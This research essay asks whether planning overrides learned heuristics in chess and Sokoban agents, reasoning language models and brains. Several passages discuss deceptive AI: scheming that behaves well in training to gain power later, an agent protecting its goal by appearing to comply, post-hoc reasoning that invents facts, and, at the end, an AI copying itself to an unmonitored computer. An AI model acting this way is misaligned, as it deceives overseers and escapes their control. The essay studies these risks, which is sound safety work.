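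But that judgement relies on knowing the right answer, and the network's own estimates are different. At the start of a forgotten puzzle, it gives an average probability of 22% to a win, 42% to a draw and 36% to a loss. In solved puzzles it gives 63% to a win. Its estimate of a win in the forgotten puzzles rises to 76% only when it receives the position after the winning move. Even when the correct move still leads after the fourteenth layer, its probability there is typically only about 39%. If the look-ahead produces a weak and uncertain signal, a rule based on the network's own uncertainty might also choose the quiet move. The network's estimate of the result can't show whether this is so, because it is computed after the last layer has shifted the signals towards safety. Nobody has yet measured how certain the look-ahead is.

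Every layer of the network adds to the same running signal, so the outcome is more like the weighted blend in Lee and colleagues' theory than a choice of one estimate over another. It is unclear whether the network contains two processes and a mechanism that chooses between them. In forgotten puzzles, the correct move keeps a median probability of 16% in the final output, and cutting the look-ahead link lowers it further, so the look-ahead still influences the probabilities even when it doesn't determine the move. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of different sizes, but they ran the interventions on only one, so it is unknown whether a preference for safety is the cause in all of them.

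Differences between the networks may partly explain the contrast with Sokoban. In the Sokoban agent, the channels that hold the routes feed the next move almost directly, whereas in Leela several later layers can still change the choice. But the experiments also differ. Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves, and there the look-ahead strongly influenced the move. Sandmann and colleagues found the overrides when they studied puzzles that Leela fails. The Sokoban experiments mostly rewrote plans in levels that the agent could already solve, so they were poorly suited to finding cases where the agent has a good plan but doesn't follow it. A comparable test would collect the levels the agent fails, read its plan at each step, and count how often the plan would have solved the level.

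## Whether written reasoning governs what a language model does

Sokoban agents and chess networks plan in internal signals that researchers have to decode, but many language models also deliberate in words that anyone can read. A language model writes text in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. It computes each token in a single pass through its layers, and the input to that pass includes every token it has already written. A *reasoning model* writes out its working, often called a *chain of thought*, before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, typically with a reward for a correct final answer, so training strengthens whatever working tends to come before correct answers.

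Written reasoning can contribute to a model's answer because a single pass has room for only a fixed number of calculations in sequence. A model that writes down an intermediate result can use it in later passes, much as a person uses paper. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that meaningless filler text can't replace the reasoning when the steps of a problem depend on one another. But Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* that the training reward doesn't require the answer to depend on the reasoning. A model might settle on an answer at the start and then write an argument for it. Written reasoning governs an answer only if changing the reasoning's conclusion would change the answer.

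### Choices that show before the reasoning starts

In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues studied how two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, choose whether to call a software tool or reply without one. Each model received a request and a list of tools. The researchers trained a probe to predict the model's choice from its internal signals just before it wrote its first token of reasoning. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random case where the model called a tool above a random case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

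The probe scored above 0.9 for both models on both sets of test questions. About 5% of the way into the reasoning, its score dropped, but it returned to nearly 1 by the end. More than 80% of the time, the probe decoded the same choice before the reasoning as at the end.

To test whether this signal affects the choice, the team averaged the early signals in cases where the model called a tool and subtracted the average for the other cases. They then added the difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it from them, while the model ran. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool set the volume. Without the intervention, the model replied that it couldn't play music. When the team added the difference, the model treated the volume control as if it could play the song, and set the volume to 100.

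According to Esakkiraja and colleagues, the pushes flipped between 7% and 79% of choices, depending on the model and the questions. The table gives the rates at the strongest setting, each measured on 100 examples. Qwen3-4B can also answer with its reasoning switched off.

| Model and questions | Pushed towards a tool | Same, reasoning off | Pushed away from a tool | Same, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
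| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 29% | 49% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 27% | 26% | 20% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | not available | 11% | not available |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | not available | 58% | not available |

A push of similar size in an unrelated direction flipped no choices. After a flip, the reasoning often justified the new choice. Two other language models compared the reasoning with and without the push, and they gave the same description for 58 of Qwen3-4B's flips towards using a tool on the When2Call questions. In 53 of these, the reasoning relied on invented facts or invented user wishes.

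*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found a similar pattern in five models that can write out their reasoning but were not trained specifically as reasoning models. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence contains an anachronism. Just before the reasoning began, a probe could predict the final answer with a score above 0.9 on most tasks. On logical puzzles, where written reasoning improved accuracy most, the probe scored only 0.69 to 0.88.

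Pushing the signals along the probe's direction flipped answers more often than pushing them equally far in random directions. In some cases, the reasoning then supported the flipped answer with a false claim. One model, asked whether it was plausible that Lionel Messi had shot a free throw, wrote that Messi is a basketball player and answered yes. In other cases, the reasoning was correct but the answer contradicted it. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

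Cox and colleagues also changed the reasoning itself. Replacing it with an ellipsis changed the answer in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 model-task pairs. But when they replaced it with similar reasoning that implied the opposite answer, the models switched answers on 52% to 78% of the anachronism questions. So the models often had an answer before they reasoned and didn't need the reasoning to give it, but contrary reasoning could still change it.

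### What an early prediction leaves open

A probe that predicts a model's choice before the model starts reasoning doesn't show that the reasoning contributed nothing to the choice. The probe may be detecting a feature of the question. For example, if a user asks for the weather and the model has a tool that reports it, a probe that detects this match will usually predict the tool call, whether or not the model has already chosen to make it.

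The 80% agreement is also hard to interpret. Suppose a model leans towards the right choice in 80 of 100 cases, then reaches the right choice in all 100 after reasoning. The early signal would match the final choice 80% of the time, even though the reasoning corrected 20 mistakes and might have changed any of the other 80 choices if it had found a fault. Some agreement would also occur by chance. In the When2Call questions, a tool call is the right response 57% of the time. If a model calls a tool at that rate, two unrelated guesses with the same bias would agree about 51% of the time. Studies that ask people for an answer before and after they deliberate face the same difficulty.

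The interventions are stronger evidence than the probes, but both teams applied their push at every step, including during the reasoning and at the final answer. The experiments therefore show that the direction affects the choice, but not that the signal present before the reasoning determined it. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest, as a next step, stopping the push before the final answer.

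The results with reasoning switched off also suggest that written reasoning affects the model's choice. Pushes towards a tool worked about twice as often in Qwen3-4B when the model reasoned first, but reasoning should have made little difference if the model had already made its choice. The reasoning may have carried the push forward, with each slightly biased sentence biasing the next. Or the longer text may have given the researchers more steps at which to push.

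In the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, Cox and colleagues found weaker early signals on most tasks, and their pushes barely changed its answers. They suggest that reasoning models compute more of the answer in the text. But Esakkiraja and colleagues left this model out of their own interventions because it sends each token through only some of the network's parts, which calls for a different technique. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found that changing the model's signals in a single layer had no effect. The pushes may therefore have failed mainly because the method doesn't suit this model.

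Arghal and colleagues' probes give a clearer hint that reasoning contributes to the model's choices. As GPT-OSS-20B moved through a grid towards a goal, a probe identified its next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Hard questions depend on the working

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked how the answer forms in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At many points in the reasoning, they estimated the model's answer with a probe, by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer, and by asking another language model that saw only the text so far. On MMLU, a set of mostly factual questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the model reading the text could identify the answer only much later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of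 graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

The researchers measured the mismatch between the internal signals and the text, with 0 meaning that both approach the answer at the same pace. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the factual questions and 0.012 on the science questions. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged somewhat behind its signals even on the hard science questions. The models backtracked or reconsidered almost only in answers where the probe's reading also shifted a lot.

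How difficult a question is depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models derived from it and found that the larger model's answers to the same factual questions were readable earlier. A stronger model may therefore not need to deliberate over a question that makes a weaker one deliberate.

Models fail at some tasks without written reasoning. Liu and colleagues chose three kinds of puzzle on which Qwen3-4B scored under 20% without it and over 90% with it. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), which tests how well models follow complicated sentence structures, Claude's accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 18.0% to 58.8% when its thinking mode was on. These gains are strong evidence that the models need to write something, but on their own they don't show which parts of the text matter.

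### Changing the text to see whether the answer follows

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted an error in one step of a model's reasoning, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly. For Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems, 22.3% on knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The model was less accurate on the sets where the error led to a wrong answer more often, scoring 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% respectively.

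The kind of error could explain part of this trend, since only the maths problems had altered numbers. When Jia and Mu planted wrong numbers in harder, multi-step arithmetic, 64.5% carried through, about 16 times the rate on school maths. When they planted false statements in words, 6.5% carried through on school maths and about 19% to 24% on the arithmetic and other computational tasks in the difficult set. The kind of error therefore matters too, but both kinds had more effect on harder tasks.

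A model that ignores an error planted in its reasoning may still be using that reasoning, because it can notice the mistake or redo the calculation correctly in the next sentence. Jia and Mu found that errors carried through less often in a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason, perhaps because such a model checks its own work. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a different test, in which removing a single step changed the answer of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, compared with less than 18% for general-purpose models.

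Evidence from edited text has another weakness. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that a model reading finished reasoning mostly copies the answer in the text and gives less weight to the steps. If so, editing a sentence that contains the answer could have a large effect even if the model doesn't use the calculation. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that in decision-making tasks, hand edits have smaller and less stable effects than resampling, in which the model writes its own alternative text.

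Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used resampling to measure how much each sentence in a model's reasoning affected its final answer. They chose ten hard maths problems that a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it, so that the model could write a different one. They kept the alternatives that differed in meaning and compared the final answers. Sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the answers most. Sentences that carried out calculations affected them less, presumably because the plan had already made those calculations likely.

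A sentence in a model's written reasoning can make a later step likely, which resembles a person's plan launching a routine. Measuring a sentence's importance by cutting the reasoning short and forcing an answer can miss this effect. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted five digits of four bits each, which gives 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary, so the correct answer is 19. An answer forced early would be 20, even if a sentence already written had made a later correction likely. When Bogdan and colleagues measured importance by forcing answers, calculations ranked highest.

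Resampling provides the best evidence here that the content of written reasoning affects the answer, because it uses text that the model itself produces. But the detailed results come from only 20 pieces of reasoning by one model, on problems chosen because the outcome was uncertain. The reasoning can also affect an answer without explaining it. *Thought Branches* describes hints that changed a model's answer but were never mentioned in its reasoning. Their influence built up gradually in the text and persisted after the researchers removed them.

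### Choosing when to deliberate

Reasoning helps with some questions and wastes time on others, so developers want models that reason only when it helps. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained a switch that chooses between a fast network and a planner in five simulated tasks, including a small version of Sokoban and a robot arm. The fast network learned from the planner's solutions to half of the levels, so it was unreliable on the others. Each move takes one unit of time, and planning adds half a unit per planned step. A ten-step plan therefore takes 15 units to make and carry out, while the fast network would take 10 if it chose the right ten moves.

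The switch is a small network trained by reinforcement learning to reach the goal quickly. Its inputs are the agent's distance from the goal, the switch's recent choices, and the fast network's uncertainty, measured in the robot-arm task by how much four copies of it disagree. In the box-pushing task, an agent with the switch needed 24.3 units on average, compared with 133.0 for one that always reacted and 44.7 for the best one that always planned. Without the uncertainty score, the average rose to 73.9, though the score made little difference in some of the other tasks.

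The switch combines ideas from several theories of the brain. It uses uncertainty, as Daw and colleagues' theory does, but only the uncertainty of the fast process. It takes into account how long planning takes, like Keramati and colleagues' rule, and it learns from experience which way of deciding earns more reward, as Kool and colleagues propose people do. The switch chose planning less often when planning took longer. It also did so when the agent's moves sometimes went wrong at random, because the agent carries out each plan without checking it. However, the planner had a perfect model of each task, so the experiment can't show whether the switch would learn to rely less on a planner with a bad model.

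In this design the fast network always proposes a move, and the planner can override it. The planner runs only when the switch calls it, so the fast network can't override a plan. In three of the tasks, Labiosa and Hanna also let the fast network keep learning from the planner's moves. As it improved, the switch called the planner less often, until the agent used only the fast network. The planner then made none of the choices but had trained the network that made them, like the planner in Sutton's Dyna.

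Language models switch between reasoning first and answering directly in two main ways. According to *AdaThinking-E* (2026), an outside instruction turns reasoning on or off in models such as Llama-Nemotron, while adaptive models choose by producing a special token that starts or skips the reasoning. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily teach a model to choose. In *ADaPT* (2026), a model trained that way reasoned at length about nearly everything, including easy tasks. A method that trains the model to choose made it answer most easy tasks quickly, with similar accuracy, and reason more on hard ones. *Learning When to Think* (2026) lists several related methods for models that also process images, including one that removes the reasoning from some training examples before reinforcement learning.

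An adaptive model thus decides whether to deliberate without deliberating first, which avoids the infinite regress that Kool and colleagues describe. The disadvantage is that a fast response controls whether any slow reasoning happens. If a hard question looks easy, the model answers at once and never reaches a deliberate conclusion that the quick answer could override. Some developers leave out the reasoning altogether. *System Switch* (2026) describes a family of open models, released in September 2026, that make decisions in a single pass. Independent tests found them weakest on questions that need arithmetic, several steps of inference or the weighing of competing considerations.

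### A devaluation test for an AI agent

None of these experiments tests whether an AI agent has habits in the psychologists' sense. Some measures of persistence could count a habit as evidence of a goal. In one task in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), a model that keeps taking measurements counts as more goal-directed, but the paper acknowledges that the model may be stuck repeating the same output.

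Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a proper devaluation test but have not run it. They would train an agent to earn rewards for particular responses to particular cues, giving one copy brief training and an identical copy long training. They would then make one outcome worthless, either by telling the agent or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase. As with rats, the final test would give no feedback. If only the copy with long training kept responding, and it still knew which response earned which outcome, that would suggest a strong habit. If both copies kept responding and knew little about the outcomes, weak goal-directed control would be the better explanation.

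Unlike rats, language models are trained on text that describes habits, so a model might keep responding after long training because it is imitating those descriptions. Schulz and Scheuber suggest describing the same training to a copy that hasn't undergone it. If that copy behaves the same way, the experiment can't distinguish a habit from imitation. In their most informative test, researchers would silence the pathway that links the cue directly to the response. If the agent then stopped responding for the worthless outcome, a habit must have been keeping information about the outcome's value from guiding its behavior, as in Coutureau and Killcross's rats. The test requires separating that pathway from the agent's goal-directed processes, which nobody has done cleanly even in the chess network.

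The closest result comes from Arghal and colleagues' grid. In one version, GPT-OSS-20B had to collect a key to open a door on the way to its goal, and it did so every time. In another version there was no door, so the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the model's suboptimal moves, 75% were towards the key. It still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, so the key was more a distraction than a competing aim.

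The researchers had not trained the model to collect keys and then made the keys worthless, so this is not a devaluation test. They suspect that the model is drawn to keys because descriptions of games link them with progress. The result still suggests that an old association can pull an agent away from its task even when the agent can see the whole grid and reason before each move.

A full test could also compare the same agent with its reasoning switched on and off. If the agent stopped responding for the worthless outcome only when its reasoning was on, the written reasoning would be supplying the sensitivity to outcomes that the fast response lacks. It would be best to devalue the outcome without telling the agent, because an agent told that the reward is now worthless could follow a simple rule to ignore certain cues, as some of Rafei and colleagues' volunteers may have done.

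## The argument from brains to AI, premise by premise

Nobody has yet run Schulz and Scheuber's devaluation test on an AI agent. Future systems can't be tested yet, so predictions about them have to rest on arguments from existing systems. Scott Alexander makes one such argument, starting from human beings, in his Astral Codex Ten essay on willpower.

Alexander writes that for a long time evolution built fixed responses into living things, such as growing towards light. Later it gave animals drives such as hunger and left them to work out how to satisfy them, for example by opening a fridge to get some cheese. Human willpower may be a contest between a planning module that pursues long-term goals and instincts that push in other directions. The winner would depend partly on fixed rules and partly on which side past rewards have strengthened more. Alexander doesn't know how true this story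 is, but it fits his current best guess at how willpower works.

The argument about AI has four premises:

1. Training first gives a network reflexes that handle the task.
2. Some of these reflexes later develop into a planner, which starts out worse than the rest at most things.
3. The network needs a policy for when to use the reflexes and when to use the planner.
4. That policy favours the reflexes at first, and with enough training it comes to favour the planner.

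If all four premises are true, AIs may show weakness of will before any AI becomes single-minded. Alexander makes the second premise depend on the theory of learned optimizers being right. He also notes that real systems may not get "enough" training, so some finished AIs might still follow their reflexes.

### Which comes first

Rats seem to follow the opposite order. Adams's rats pressed a lever in a goal-directed way after brief training and out of habit after long training. But an adult rat can already plan before it learns the task. A network that starts from random parameters has to learn to plan as well, and simple reflexes are usually easier to reach by small steps. Children, who plan very little in the two-step task, are a closer comparison than adult rats.

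Modern training, however, often puts a network in the rat's position. Developers of reasoning models first train a network on a vast amount of text, then use reinforcement learning on new tasks, so any ability to plan that the network picked up from the text is available from the first trial. Practice could then move control away from planning, as it did in Labiosa and Hanna's experiment, where the fast network learned from the planner until the agent stopped planning. Leela doesn't fit the first premise either, because its external search, which programmers wrote by hand, worked before the network had learned anything. The premise is most plausible for a network that learns both the task and how to plan from nothing, as the Sokoban agent did.

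Researchers have observed both orders in a simpler kind of behaviour. When a network must label a picture after seeing a few labelled examples in its prompt, it can look up the answer among the examples (*in-context learning*) or use a pairing of picture and label that training stored in its parameters (*in-weights learning*). Neither is planning, but looking up the answer adapts at once when the labels change, while the stored pairing doesn't, so they differ in much the same way as goal-directed actions and habits.

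*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a network that relied on its prompt early in training. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it used both the prompt and stored pairings. After that the stored pairings dominated, though the later strategy still took some information about the labels from the prompt. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as the network dismantling its flexible, prompt-based circuit while its loss continues to fall. Some evidence suggests that L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, helps preserve the flexible strategy.

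This looks like the overtrained rat, except that the rat keeps its capacity for goal-directed behaviour. We know this because the behaviour came back when Coutureau and Killcross silenced the infralimbic cortex. If a network really loses its flexible circuit, there is nothing left for a habit to override, and no intervention on the finished network could bring the circuit back.

The order can also run the other way. In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025), a network that classified characters from the Omniglot image set used its prompt first and its weights later. A network that predicted points on a sine curve relied on its weights first and came to prefer the prompt only late in training, mainly when the examples there were reliable. The weights probably came first because storing an approximate curve is easier than learning to infer one from examples.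 Which strategy comes first therefore depends on which is easier to learn for a given task, and the same is probably true of reflexes and planners.

### Weights instead of a referee

Alexander's third premise doesn't require a separate part that chooses between the reflexes and the planner. It is unclear whether the brain has one, and there is less reason to expect one in a network. Gradient descent changes all the parameters in whatever direction lowers the average loss. If a planner and a set of reflexes both add to the score of each possible action, the strength of each contribution depends on parameters that gradient descent adjusts like any others.

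Training might do little to set the balance between the planner and the reflexes, as an invented example for the warehouse robot shows. Suppose the robot trains on 1,000 situations, and the planner and the reflexes favour the same move in 990 of them. In the other ten they disagree, and the planner is right in seven. A network in which the planner always wins makes three mistakes, compared with seven if the reflexes always win. Training therefore favours the planner, but only by four situations in 1,000, because any balance produces the right move in the 990 where they agree. If none of the 1,000 situations included a spilled pallet, the robot will respond to one using whatever balance it happened to learn from the others.

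Something like this seems to have happened in Leela, where a late preference for safe moves suits ordinary games but displaces winning sacrifices in positions that almost never came up in training. An animal that made such a mistake could learn from the result and adjust. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, no current AI can learn fully continuously, and an AI's knowledge is fixed once training ends. So a badly set balance can persist in a network however often it causes the same mistake.

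*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) proposes that a network can switch strategies without a separate mechanism to choose between them, because training trades off how much a solution lowers the loss against how complex the solution is. A memorized solution is more complex than a general rule but can fit the training cases better, so it may become worth its complexity as training goes on. The same shift appears in a single-layer network, which never develops the circuit that earlier explanations relied on. On this account, the comparison between strategies happens during training, over many examples, whereas in Daw and colleagues' theory the brain compares them afresh for each action.

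Gradient descent also makes one version of the weak-willed AI unlikely, the one with a capable planner that never affects its output. The correction that a planner's parameters receive depends on how much the planner affects the output. If the network multiplies the planner's signal by 0.01 before adding it to the output, plain gradient descent gives a parameter inside the planner about a hundredth of the correction it would get at full strength. A planner that never affected the output would therefore hardly improve. Training is more likely to produce a planner that affects the output in some situations but not in others. A real network may have a different balance between reflexes and planner for each kind of situation, and some of these balances may never shift toward the planner, whereas Alexander's story suggests a single balance that gradually does.

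### Planners with goals of their own

Drummond and Niv write that the brain's two systems both serve the person's interests and differ only in their algorithms. Daw and colleagues make the same assumption when they treat search and stored values as two estimates of the same future reward. If two estimates are of the same quantity, it makes sense to trust the more certain one.

A planner with a different objective breaks this assumption. Suppose the maze agent that searches for red things instead of doors also has a reflex to step towards any nearby door. In a new maze, the door is blue and a red lamp stands in a corner. The planner may have a very certain estimate of the route to the lamp, so the uncertainty rule would give it control. Lee and colleagues' measure of reliability wouldn't help either, because it is based on how well a planner's model predicts the next state, and this planner's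 model of the maze is perfect. Both rules can detect a planner that is wrong about the world, but neither can detect that an accurate planner has the wrong objective.

The fourth premise has the same gap. Training gives a planner more influence when its plans score well. In mazes where every door is red, a planner that searches for red things scores as well as one that searches for doors, so more training there would strengthen the planner without correcting its objective.

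Humans show that a capable planner's goals can differ from what the process that made it optimized for. Alexander's example is the sex drive, which led to reproduction before contraception existed. People can understand why the drive evolved and still not want as many children as possible. Alexander says he wants children but feels no urge to donate to hundreds of sperm banks.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, gives an example of the planner resisting correction within a single lifetime. His *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”* (2020) describes a person who refuses to try a drug for fear of becoming addicted. The person foresees that the drug would produce a reward signal, which would install a new goal. Byrnes regards most productivity tricks as milder versions of the same thing, in which people manipulate their own future rewards. The agent in Hubinger and colleagues'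 five-round grid also protects its goal, but by appearing to comply.

Byrnes also warns that the brain and a trained network may be different kinds of learner. In one kind, an outer process searches through possible algorithms and keeps the ones that score well. In the other, which Byrnes calls a *steered optimizer*, the designers write the learning algorithm and steer it with rewards while it runs.

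| | Search over algorithms | Steered optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| What the outer process does | Runs the inner algorithm, scores it and changes it by gradient descent | Watches the inner algorithm and sends it rewards or other signals |
| Where the inner algorithm comes from | Training finds it, so it could be anything | Programmers write it to learn, model the world, plan and act |
| Its objective | It may have none, and programmers don't know it by default | It forms goals from the signals, but programmers don't know its current goals by default |
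| Training episodes | Probably millions | Possibly one very long episode |

The human brain fits both columns. Evolution searched through brain designs over many generations, and within each life, Byrnes thinks, other parts of the brain steer the cortex. Alexander's argument uses the first comparison, treating gradient descent as a counterpart of evolution. The theories of arbitration describe what happens within a life, when a rat or a person with a finished brain design learns a task. A finding about overtrained rats therefore isn't evidence for or against Alexander's first premise without a further argument about which kind of training the rats' learning resembles.

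### What thinking costs

Two of the main theories of arbitration explain habits by the time and effort that planning takes. Keramati and colleagues' account is based on time, and Kool and colleagues' account adds effort. Neither explanation applies within a single pass through a network like Leela. The network computes every layer whatever move it plays, so ignoring the look-ahead doesn't make the move any faster.

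The disadvantage of a planner arises during training instead, because it takes up parameters and layers that could do something else. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, the forum post that compares networks to a grandmaster with one second to move, makes a related argument. A tree search repeats the same step many times, and a network that passes through each layer once would need a separate copy of the step in each layer that performs it. The post therefore predicts that such networks will use stacks of heuristics that borrow parts of a search procedure, rather than a clean search. It makes an exception for designs with more repetition, where the argument would need rethinking. The Sokoban agent is one such design. It applies the same layers several times before each move, and researchers found a fairly clean planner in it.

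Written reasoning is also repetitive and takes time, since every token needs another pass through the model. Penalizing long answers encourages the model to reason only when the benefit outweighs the penalty, much as Keramati and colleagues' rat does. Labiosa and Hanna's switch learned to do this when each planning step used up time. But the developer chooses the size of the penalty and could set it to zero.

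The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, thinks that a bond trader who has absorbed the right rules of thumb will often outperform one who reasons explicitly about every trade, although the same rules might fail in another market. He expects heuristics to have this advantage in any mind with limited resources that faces a limited range of situations, including very advanced AIs. If so, even a system trained for a long time would keep many heuristics, and the shift in Alexander's fourth premise would not produce a purely planning agent.

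Fatigue has no obvious counterpart in an AI's neural network. In an exchange with Byrnes, Alexander pointed out that people find it easier to do the noble thing on stimulants, and harder when they are drunk, tired, sick or stressed. He took this as evidence that base and noble motives come from different places in the brain. Byrnes replied that the brainstem may score any plan lower if it demands concentration, and lower still when the person is tired. In both explanations, the balance between base and noble motives depends on the state of the body. A network's parameters are the same after ten hours of work as at the start, so human lapses from exhaustion are poor evidence that an AI would lapse.

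### One learner with rival plans

The argument from willpower assumes that the human mind contains a planner and something else that opposes it. Byrnes disputes this. *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety* summarizes his view that the brain uses a form of model-based reinforcement learning, and that even desires for compassion and justice come, directly or indirectly, from innate drives.

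In *Big picture of motivation* (last revised June 2026), Byrnes describes how he thinks this works. The cortex produces a thought, which may be a plan such as "I will go to the gym". Circuits that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, mostly in the striatum, predict what the thought would lead to, such as a sweet taste or a burst of fear. The hypothalamus and brainstem, whose rules are mostly innate, judge the thought as good or bad using these predictions and their own information about hunger or pain. A thought judged good persists and can control the muscles, while a bad one gives way to another. If "what if I went to the café instead?" then scores higher, it replaces the plan to go to the gym.

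On this account, decisions are largely comparisons between one thought and the next. Byrnes imagines a fish swimming left towards its cave when it thinks of turning right to a reef. If that thought scores worse than the thought of the cave, the fish swims on, perhaps with a slight twitch to the right. Rats at a fork in a maze do seem to imagine the two routes one after the other, judging by recordings from the hippocampus.

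Byrnes thinks that a hunger striker's desires for freedom and for food both come from innate drives and compete the way hunger competes with sleepiness, though the strike may look like a clear case of reason against instinct. He warns against treating either the learning part of the brain or the innate part as a separate agent, and compares them to two interlocking gears in one machine. The cortex can't sustain a thought that the innate part rejects, and the innate part has no understanding of the world and no plans.

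Overriding does occur elsewhere in this model. The innate part usually accepts the striatum's guess about how good a thought is, but sometimes replaces it. For example, an animal short of salt may approach something that past experience marks as unpleasant, because another predictor signals that salt is coming. In that case a current need overrides a stored value, whereas the overtrained rat acts out of habit even though it no longer wants the food.

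Byrnes presents this as his own belief, not a consensus. Alexander objected that weakness of will doesn't feel like a choice between plans. When he tries to sit still in meditation and feels an itch, the urge to scratch persists long after he has run out of new ways to think about it. Byrnes suggested that the brainstem forces attention back to the itch, which makes it hard to keep thinking about sitting still. The lesion experiments are a more serious problem for a completely unified picture, because damage to one region removes habits and damage to another removes sensitivity to outcomes. But Byrnes uses "model-based" very broadly, for any learner that has a model of the world, learns from reward, and makes some use of the model in choosing. Such a learner could still contain stored responses.

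If Byrnes is right, human weakness of will is weak evidence for Alexander's conclusion. On this view, a person who stays on the sofa is acting on the plan that scored best at that moment, and no reflex has overridden the planner. The AI counterpart would be a system that plans competently and has several objectives, and the most prominent features of the situation would determine which one it pursues. That system would also be hard to predict, but better planning wouldn't necessarily make it more single-minded.

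### Why heuristics might protect us

A reassuring conclusion is still possible, because a planner with a dangerous objective does harm only if it can steer the whole system, and several of the findings suggest that it often can't. Leela can find a winning move and play another, and GPT-OSS-20B goes off to collect a useless key. Carlsmith thinks that humans also live much of their lives between autopilot and the explicit pursuit of a goal, so a very capable mind need not be consistently goal-directed.

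The protection would matter most against *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. Carlsmith argues that scheming may require cleaner planning than ordinary helpfulness does. A helpful assistant could get much of its reward through good habits and tastes, but a schemer's good behaviour has to depend on a calculation that behaving well will help it gain power, and it must be ready to stop when the calculation changes. Any habits that produced the good behaviour would have to be under the planner's control.

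Heuristics might also make a schemer worse at its job. Carlsmith imagines two people who apply to work on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to support animal charities, while Fred simply enjoys the tasks. Fred will probably do the work better, because Bob's compassion slows him down even though he has good reasons to perform well. If an AI's values and skills are mixed together in the same way, a hidden aim may make it do worse in training, and gradient descent would then work against that aim. But many people do good work in jobs they don't care about, and Carlsmith treats the question as open.

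*Clarifying mesa-optimization* adds that if planning emerges gradually from heuristics, researchers will have time to study it while it is still weak. The post offers less hope for tools that could detect planning, because gradual growth leaves no clear moment at which a network starts to plan.

Adam Scholl drew some comfort from human brains. Scholl read Wang and colleagues' theory, in which dopamine-driven learning builds a second learner in the prefrontal cortex, as an example of one learning process producing another. If brains work like this, people should be full of learned optimizers, yet these rarely cause catastrophic failures. Scholl defined catastrophic as leading to the organism's death, and suggested that anorexia came closest. An optimizer for thinness might arise in a brain and sometimes gain enough power to pursue that goal at the expense of almost all others.

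One reply disputed the example. People with anorexia have a high death rate, but according to the reply they rarely starve to death, and many of the deaths are suicides, which don't follow from a goal of being thin. Schizophrenia has a comparable suicide rate without any such goal. Long-term damage from starvation would fit the idea better, but it supports a weaker claim.

Others questioned what counts as a catastrophe. In evolutionary terms, it would be a life with few descendants, and by that measure using contraception is a very common failure. Another participant suggested that dopamine keeps training the prefrontal cortex throughout life, so a pattern of thought that brings less reward should weaken within days. Scholl doubted that this safeguard would hold as the inner system grew more powerful. Some AI researchers rejected the argument's starting point, because Wang and colleagues'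 results describe how a network behaves and don't show that it searches.

Even if Scholl's observation is correct, it only weakly supports optimism about AI. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to eliminate brains that destroyed their owners, and developers have had no comparable process for networks. People also have roughly similar abilities and live among others who can restrain them. Scholl raised the possibility that the human safeguard is a trick that doesn't scale, or that human optimizers are not very powerful.

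### Why the planner might win when it matters

A planner could lose most of its conflicts with heuristics and still be dangerous. People plan more when the stakes are high and planning improves their results, and both rats and people rely on knowledge of outcomes before a habit has formed. An AI might be able to do the most harm in situations that are both important and new, such as its first real opportunity to copy itself to an unmonitored computer. Heuristics formed during routine office tasks might have no strong response to that situation, and then nothing would compete with the plan.

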